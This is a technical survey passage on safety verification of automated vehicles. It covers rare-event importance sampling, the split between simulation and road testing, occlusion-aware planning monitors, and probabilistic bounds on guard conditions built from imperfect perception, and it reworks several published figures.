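The search needs a criticality function that changes gradually as a situation becomes more dangerous. A yes-or-no measure cannot guide the search until the first critical event has occurred. Time-to-collision (TTC) can have the same problem because it is infinite while no collision is predicted.

A criticality function can also steer the simulation towards one kind of accident and away from another. Suppose a crash can happen in two ways, A with probability 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. The function responds only to A, so the guided simulation produces A often but B only once in 100,000 runs on average. A batch of 1,000 runs then has a 99% chance of containing no B crashes. In that case the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value of 10⁻⁶, and the confidence interval is narrow because it is calculated from a batch without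 B crashes. In the other 1% of batches, a single B crash has a weight of 0.09 and raises the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 90 times too high. The weights remove the bias on average over many batches, but an engineer normally runs only one.

Even a criticality function that guides the search well may define danger too narrowly. In the bridge experiment, the guided driver also drifted away from the pillar more often than the unguided one. The function rates this drift as safe, although on a real road it could put the car in the oncoming lane.

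### Searching over scenario parameters

In *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* (2025), which Fränzle did not co-author, Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues apply importance sampling to the parameters of a logical scenario rather than to the choices within a run. The method assumes that the same parameters always give the same result.

The 2025 method begins with optimistic optimization, a search that divides the parameter range into cells and keeps splitting those where high criticality seems possible, so dangerous regions end up with many small cells. Grujic and colleagues had used this search earlier to find conditions in which a car battery overheats or charges too slowly, without estimating their probability. The 2025 method adds a second stage, which keeps the cells fixed and draws new runs from them. The chance of picking a cell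 rises with its average criticality, but by at most a factor of two, so the focus on dangerous regions comes mainly from the number of cells there.

The estimate uses only the new runs, because each run in the search stage depends on the results of earlier ones. The 2018 confidence intervals for TUTS come from bootstrapping without this separation. Bootstrapping recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the runs and treats the runs as independent, although the algorithm adapts after every run.

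In the braking experiment, a simulated car with adaptive cruise control follows another car on a motorway at a time headway of 1.5 s. The car in front then brakes abruptly from a speed between 24 and 32 m/s to one between 15 and 20 m/s, with all values in each range equally likely. The criticality function is the largest amount by which the gap falls short of its target, divided by 15 m. An event is critical when this value reaches 0.85, a shortfall of 12.75 m. At 20 m/s the target gap is 30 m, so the cars would still be about 17 m apart and would not have crashed.

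Each test used 1,000 runs, 150 of them for the search, and Henning-Günther and colleagues repeated it 40 times. Every guided test found at least one critical event, while most of the random tests found none. One guided test gave a 95% confidence interval from 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.81 × 10⁻⁵ for the probability of a critical event per braking manoeuvre of this kind. A random test without a critical event gives an upper bound of 3.68 × 10⁻³, and it would take nearly 38,000 random runs without a critical event to match the guided test's upper bound. Calculating a rate per hour also requires the scenario's exposure and realistic distributions for the two speeds.

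The advantage was less consistent when the researchers also varied the headway and the maximum braking and raised the threshold to 0.99. Over 20 tests, the median variance was still lower than with random sampling, but one outlier made the mean variance higher. Henning-Günther and colleagues attribute the outlier to a skewed proposal distribution, a general problem of importance sampling. The example with crashes A and B shows how such an outlier can arise.

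Fränzle has also worked on computing bounds on such probabilities without sampling, using models called probabilistic hybrid automata. These combine continuous motion, discrete switching (for example between cruising and emergency braking) and chance. In 2008 he, Holger Hermanns and Tino Teige translated the behaviour of such a model over a fixed number of steps into a logical formula with random choices. A solver then bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state, assuming the worst case wherever the model leaves a decision open. The bound covers every run within those steps, including a crash like B that a guided search might miss, and it needs no confidence level. But the method requires a complete mathematical description of the system, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the model's size and the number of steps. The driver model in the bridge experiment is far too complex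 for this method, while sampling requires only a working simulation.

### Dividing the tests between simulation and the road

Both approaches assume that the model matches reality, and checking this takes road tests. Böde, Büker and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Splitting of Test and Simulation Cases*, ask how much of each kind of testing gives a required level of safety at the lowest cost. Fränzle is one of the six authors. They start from the inequality

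P(real system is safe) ≥ P(simulated system is safe, if the model is valid) × P(model is valid).

"Safe" here means the system meets its requirements. The inequality follows from splitting the probability into two cases, a valid model and an invalid one, and dropping the second. Simulated tests estimate the first factor on the right. Road recordings estimate the second by showing whether the model can reproduce what happened.

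Suppose m simulated kilometres produce no failure and the model can reproduce all n recorded road kilometres. If δₛ and δ_w are the accepted chances of error in the two statistical statements, the bounds on the failure rate per kilometre are

εₛ = 1 − δₛ^(1/m) and ε_w = 1 − δ_w^(1/n).

For a required confidence X and safety level Y, the engineer then minimizes the total cost cₛm + c_w n, where cₛ and c_w are the costs per kilometre, subject to

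(1 − δₛ)(1 − δ_w) ≥ X and (1 − εₛ)(1 − ε_w) ≥ Y.

Böde and colleagues assume, for illustration, costs of €10 per road kilometre and €0.10 per simulated kilometre, and estimate potential savings of over 90% compared with road testing alone.

### Whether the split saves money

The formulas do not support this figure for a single system. The calculation below uses the paper's costs and formulas, but its results do not appear in the paper.

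For 99% confidence and a failure bound of one in a million per kilometre, road testing alone needs 4.6 million km without a failure and costs about €46 million. Splitting the testing between road and simulation means dividing both the 1% chance of error and the permitted failure rate between two statements. If both statements get the same confidence, the cheapest solution is 5.8 million road kilometres and 58 million simulated ones, costing about €64 million in total. Choosing the two confidence levels freely lowers the total only to about €59 million.

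Validating the simulation model takes at least as many road kilometres as testing the system directly, however much simulation is run. The road recordings must support a failure bound of at most one in a million with at least 99% confidence, which requires at least 4.6 million km.

The 90% saving appears to come from the choice of baseline. The published paper uses a stricter failure bound of 1.375 × 10⁻⁷ per kilometre, for which the equal-confidence split costs about €466 million. It compares the split with driving several hundred million kilometres on the road, a distance taken from another researcher's earlier work. At €10 per kilometre, 500 million km would cost €5 billion, and the split would be 91% cheaper. But under the paper's own formula, road testing alone meets the same bound after 33.5 million km, which would cost €335 million.

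Using one validated model for several systems does save effort. Böde and colleagues mention this possibility, which requires the model to describe only the environment and not the system under test. The road recordings are then needed only once, while each system needs its own simulated tests. The table uses the bound of one in a million and equal confidence levels.

| Systems tested | Road tests alone | Split | Difference in cost |
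|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €46 million | €64 million | 39% more |
| 2 | €92 million | €69 million | 25% less |
| 10 | €461 million | €92 million | 80% less |
| 27 | €1,243 million | €122 million | 90% less |

The split thus reduces total testing from the second system onwards, and the reduction reaches 90% at about the 27th. A new software version counts as another system if it would otherwise need a full set of road tests. However, an error in the shared model affects the safety case of every system that relies on it.

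The savings also depend on what counts as a valid model. Böde and colleagues distinguish three levels of validity. The weakest requires only that the model can reproduce every real recording. The next also rules out simulated sequences that could not occur in reality, and the strictest requires each sequence to be as likely in the model as on the road. For simplicity they use the weakest, and they note that engineers still lack a tool to check even that.

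The weakest level is not enough for estimating a failure rate. A model might be able to reproduce a dangerous cut-in but generate it a hundred times too rarely. It would pass the check, but the simulated failure rate for cut-ins would be a hundred times too low. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because its weights use the model's own probabilities.

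## Bounding the risk of decisions based on uncertain perception

In a simulation, engineers can compute criticality from exact positions and speeds, but a car on the road has only percepts, the individual outputs of its perception system, such as "pedestrian in this grid cell". If the system misses a stationary car ahead, the computed time to collision (TTC) is infinite, as on an empty road.

Automated vehicles misperceive their surroundings far more often than they can be allowed to have accidents. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) reports that object detection rates in complex road scenes often drop below two thirds, and that classification accuracy easily falls below 90% in poor visibility. Human drivers cover considerably more than a million kilometres between injury accidents, and the public expects automated vehicles to do better. Most of these perception errors are hazards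 that involve no fault, since they occur while the sensors and software work as built.

Fränzle has worked on two parts of the problem: people whom the sensors cannot see, and percepts that are wrong.

### People the sensors cannot see

In three papers, Fränzle, Sebastian vom Dorff of the car supplier DENSO and others account for hidden or unpredictable people by computing where they could go. The earliest, *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving* (vom Dorff, Böddeker et al., 2020), proposes a lightweight design for planning a car's path safely without a back-up driver.

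*Safe, Deterministic Trajectory Planning for Unstructured and Partially Occluded Environments* (vom Dorff, Kneissl and Fränzle, 2021) uses a parking garage as its test case. Its safety monitor uses an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into cells and records which ones are occupied. The monitor treats every cell hidden from the sensors as if a pedestrian were standing there, and computes the area these imagined pedestrians could reach at an assumed top speed. The planner looks for a path that avoids this area and ends in a full stop. If a new path touches the area, the monitor rejects it and the car continues on the last accepted path, which also ends in a stop.

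The monitor predicts movement with a cellular automaton, which updates each cell according to the state of its neighbours. A simple automaton spreads in a fixed pattern at a fixed pace. In *Mixed-Neighborhood, Multi-speed Cellular Automata for Safety-Aware Pedestrian Prediction*, vom Dorff, Cheng and colleagues (2021) mix different neighbourhoods and vary the update rate. This brings the automaton closer to more elaborate prediction methods while still requiring little computation.

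In the simulated garage, the car drove at up to 20 km/h. With a planning horizon of 1.5 s and pedestrians moving at up to 1 m/s, it completed all three test routes without entering the area a pedestrian might reach. At 2 m/s, all three routes were critical or hazardous. One reason is that the planner kept only the car's centre of gravity out of the area, so the rest of the car could overlap it. People normally walk faster than 1 m/s, and a running child is faster than 2 m/s, so the favourable result applies only to slow pedestrians.

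The method also assumes that the sensors perceive everything in their field of view perfectly. If the classifier mistakes a visible pedestrian for a waste bin, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Guard conditions

Wrong percepts are the subject of two papers with the main title *Safer Than Perception*. Both concern guard conditions, logical conditions on percepts that must hold before a vehicle starts a risky manoeuvre. In their shared example, an obstacle blocks the car's lane and the car considers driving round it through the oncoming lane. The guard condition has two parts:

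guard = necessary AND safe.

The occupancy grid here also records what kind of object is in each cell. "Necessary" is true if the system reports an obstacle in at least one of ten cells in the car's own lane. "Safe" is true if it reports no pedestrian up to 20 cells ahead in the oncoming lane, no car up to 40 cells ahead, and no motorcycle up to 60 cells ahead. The checks for cars and motorcycles also include a few cells behind.

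Many perception errors don't affect "necessary", because one correct report is enough to make it true, and mistaking a tyre for a piece of debris makes no difference. "Safe" combines 635 percepts, and a single false report makes it false. If each percept had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a false alarm, an empty oncoming lane would pass the check only 53% of the time.

A false positive occurs when the guard condition evaluates to true although it would be false if all percepts were correct. The car then starts a manoeuvre that it should not. (The formal definition in the 2024 paper mistakenly reverses this, but the paper's calculations use the standard meaning.) A false negative means that the car forgoes a manoeuvre that would have been safe. Fränzle and Hein assume that the car does something safer instead, so they treat false positives as the risk and false negatives as a loss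 of performance.

### Bounding the error rate of a given condition

The paper by Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023), *Safer Than Perception*, shows how to bound the error rate of a guard condition from the error rates of its percepts. For a condition Φ, the false-positive rate satisfies

FPR(Φ) ≤ maxₘ Σₗ Πᵢ P(lᵢ | mᵢ).

Here m ranges over all real scenes in which Φ is false, and l over all combinations of percepts for which Φ evaluates to true. P(lᵢ | mᵢ) is an upper limit on the probability of percept lᵢ when the truth about that item is mᵢ. For each scene, the engineer adds up the probabilities of all the misleading combinations, and then takes the largest sum across scenes, which doesn't require knowing how often each scene occurs.

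Going through every combination would take too long for a large condition, so the proofs in *Safer Than Perception* also supply rules for building up the bound piece by piece. For two conditions A and B with true-positive rates TPR and false-positive rates FPR, the upper limits combine as follows:

- TPR(A and B) = TPR(A) · TPR(B)
- FPR(A or B) = FPR(A) + FPR(B) − FPR(A) · FPR(B)
- FPR(A and B) is at most the largest of FPR(A) · TPR(B), TPR(A) · FPR(B) and FPR(A) · FPR(B)

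Suppose two cells each have a true-positive rate of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. The condition "A or B" has a false-positive rate of 0.36, while "A and B" has a rate of at most 0.17, reached when only one of the cells is occupied. If every real object covered both cells, this scene could not occur, and the rate for "A and B" would drop to 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Knowing which scenes can occur in the real world can therefore lower the bound considerably.

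The multiplication requires an assumption the authors call independent labelling. Once the real scene is known, an error in one percept must not make errors in the others more or less likely.

### Rewriting the condition

Fränzle and Hein use knowledge about the world to change the condition itself. They call two conditions world-equivalent if they agree in every situation that can occur. Such conditions can still disagree when percepts are wrong, because faulty percepts can describe situations that cannot occur.

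Their example is a region of 15 cells directly in front of the car, three deep and five wide. The car can ignore flat obstacles smaller than six cells, because it can drive over them or pass them within its lane. A relevant obstacle therefore covers at least six cells. With perfect perception, the conditions "at least one cell reports an obstacle" and "at least six cells report an obstacle" are either both true or both false.

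With imperfect perception they differ widely. The calculation assumes that each cell has a true-positive rate of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, that errors are independent and that an obstacle covers exactly six cells. In an empty region, the number of false reports follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of a false alarm when k reports are required is

Σᵢ₌ₖ¹⁵ C(15, i) · 0.2ⁱ · 0.8¹⁵⁻ⁱ.

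| Reports required | False alarm in an empty region | Single obstacle missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | 0.0000015 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.00006 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.352 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.166 |

(The miss rates follow from the paper's formula. For two reports, the paper itself prints a rate ten times higher, apparently by mistake.)

Requiring six reports instead of one cuts the probability of a false alarm by a factor of about 16, from 0.965 to 0.061. The probability of detecting a single obstacle falls to 0.834, close to the 0.85 of an individual cell. However, the probability that all six occupied cells report the obstacle is only 0.377, and every other detection needs false reports from empty cells to reach six.

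Whether a higher threshold makes the car safer depends on the condition's role in the guard. In "necessary", a false alarm can send the car into the oncoming lane needlessly, so requiring more reports helps. In "safe", the dangerous error is missing an oncoming vehicle. If that vehicle covered six of 15 cells with the same error rates, raising the threshold from one report to six would increase the probability of missing it from about 1 in 650,000 to 1 in 6. But keeping the threshold at one would block overtaking in 96.5% of cases when the lane is free. Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that combining such conditions in one guard may require compromises.

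### Finding the best version with an integer program

The 2024 paper automates this compromise. The engineer sets a limit θ on the false-positive rate, and an optimization program searches for the world-equivalent condition with the highest true-positive rate within that limit.

Fränzle and Hein explain the method with three cells. The guard should be true when exactly two are occupied, and in reality it never happens that exactly one is. If the system reports exactly one occupied cell, at least one percept must be wrong, and the engineer is free to decide what the guard should do. There are three such patterns, one for each cell. The variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 if the guard accepts the pattern and 0 if it rejects it. Both error rates are linear in these variables, so the task is an integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which solvers exist:

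maximize TPR(x₁, x₂, x₃) subject to FPR(x₁, x₂, x₃) ≤ θ, with each xᵢ either 0 or 1.

The paper gives no numbers for this example, but the cell rates of 0.85 and 0.2 can illustrate it. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the three possible pairs of occupied cells are equally likely, and that scenes with all three cells occupied are too rare to affect the rates. If the guard rejects all three patterns, its false-positive rate is 0.096 and its true-positive rate is 0.629. Each pattern it accepts adds 0.128 to the false-positive rate and about 0.07 to the true-positive rate. With a limit of 0.25, the program accepts only one pattern, because a second would raise the false-positive rate to 0.352. Accepting one gives a false-positive rate of 0.224 and a true-positive rate of 0.699.

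The size of this program doubles with every added percept, so the method becomes impractical with considerably more than 20 percepts, and the overtaking guard has 645. Fränzle and Hein therefore group equally likely patterns, so the solver only has to determine how many patterns in each group to accept. This works best when many cells have the same error rates. Since sensors usually perform worse at a distance, a real grid would need more groups than the example does.

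Rewriting the condition can reduce the false-alarm rate only so far. In the 15-cell example, any pattern of six or more occupied cells might be a real obstacle, so the condition has to accept it. Requiring six reports already rejects every other pattern, so no world-equivalent version can have a false-alarm rate below 0.061. If the limit is set lower than that, the program has no solution.

Knowing more about obstacles would reduce false alarms. For example, if every obstacle were a solid rectangle of two by three cells and only one could be present, just 10 of the 5,005 possible six-cell patterns could be real. Accepting only those ten would bring false alarms down to about 9 × 10⁻⁵. But the system would perceive a real obstacle in exactly the right cells only about 5% of the time, so a useful condition would also have to accept patterns that nearly match.

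### Correlated errors and partly visible obstacles

Fränzle and Hein argue that results improve exponentially on a finer grid. If each of the 15 cells is split into four with the same error rates, an obstacle covers 24 of 60 cells. Requiring 24 reports then gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003 and a detection rate of about 92%, both better than with 15 cells.

This holds only if the errors in the smaller cells are independent. If the four parts of an old cell always give the same result, the finer grid leaves the false-alarm rate at 0.061. Real errors are probably partly correlated, because a classifier that mistakes a pedestrian for a waste bin will tend to do so in all the cells that the pedestrian covers.

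A cause that affects the whole region is worse. If low sun prevents the camera from reporting anything in 1% of encounters, the car misses at least 1% of obstacles, whatever the threshold. The calculation that assumes independence gives 0.00015% for a threshold of one, which is more than 6,000 times too low.

Lighting can have effects of this kind. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) examined TaxiNet, a neural network that helps to steer a taxiing aircraft using camera images, and put the probability of an error at 0.030 for two successive bright stretches and 0.551 for two dark ones. The difference was visible only because the study modelled bright and dark conditions separately instead of pooling the data.

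Fränzle and Hein expect correlations between neighbouring cells and leave them to future work. They argue that the benefit should be similar in kind, because real objects are connected too, and a guard condition can use this to distinguish them from scattered false reports. The argument is plausible for small local errors, but connectedness does not help when glare blinds the whole camera. Guard conditions can also include visibility requirements, such as the absence of dense fog. The car would then attempt the manoeuvre only in visibility conditions for which engineers have measured the error rates, provided that it recognizes those conditions correctly.

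The assumption about obstacle size can also fail at the edge of the region, because an obstacle enters the 15 cells gradually as the car approaches. When only three of its six cells are inside, "at least one" is true and "at least six" is false even with perfect perception, so the two conditions are no longer equivalent. With the example's error rates, the chance of detecting the obstacle at that moment is 34%. A larger region gives the car more time to detect the whole obstacle but also contains more empty cells that can produce false reports.

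### The distance to a safety target

A false-alarm rate of 0.061 is far too high for a real car. The planner in the parking garage computes a new path every tenth of a second. If a guard condition with this error rate were evaluated as often, and the errors were independent over time, it would produce a false alarm every 1.6 seconds on average. A car travelling at 100 km/h takes 10,000 hours to cover a million kilometres, during which the condition would be evaluated 360 million times. Limiting false alarms to one in that distance requires a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per evaluation. The actual requirement may be less strict because not every false alarm causes an accident, but a rate of 0.061 would still be several orders of magnitude too high.

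Combining evaluations over time could close part of the gap. If false alarms are independent, the probability of seven in a row is 0.061⁷, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. But the car would detect a real obstacle seven times in a row in only 28% of cases. False alarms also may not be independent, since a reflection that causes one will often still be there a tenth of a second later. Fränzle and Hein plan to include time in their analysis, because correct reports tend to persist longer than false ones.

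The acceptable rate also depends on the situation. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), equally likely perception failures reduced safety more in fast driving on open roads than at intersections. A single θ for all manoeuvres would therefore be too strict in some places or too lenient in others.

The assumption that the car has a safer alternative is equally important. It is reasonable for overtaking, where a false negative usually means that the car waits behind the obstacle, but much less reasonable for detecting the obstacle in the first place. With a threshold of six reports, the car misses one obstacle in six, and it will not brake for an obstacle it has not detected. The alternative has to work without the failed percepts, for instance by using another sensor. The full stop at the end of every path in the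 parking garage is a possible fallback, but the monitor that triggers it also relies on correct perception of everything in view.

Fränzle and Hein had no experimental results when they published the method, and its implementation was still under way as a student project. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) adjust the safety envelope around the vehicle instead of changing the decision logic. They limit the probability that the envelope is smaller than it would have to be if the car could observe everything.

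*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) presents a method for correcting the perception system's output during driving. In 54 simulated scenarios, the car drove safely every time with perfect perception but failed in 45 with learned perception, by hitting the car in front or leaving its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe. In the other 12, the perception errors exceeded the range the researchers had derived from their data, so the method's safety guarantee did not apply.
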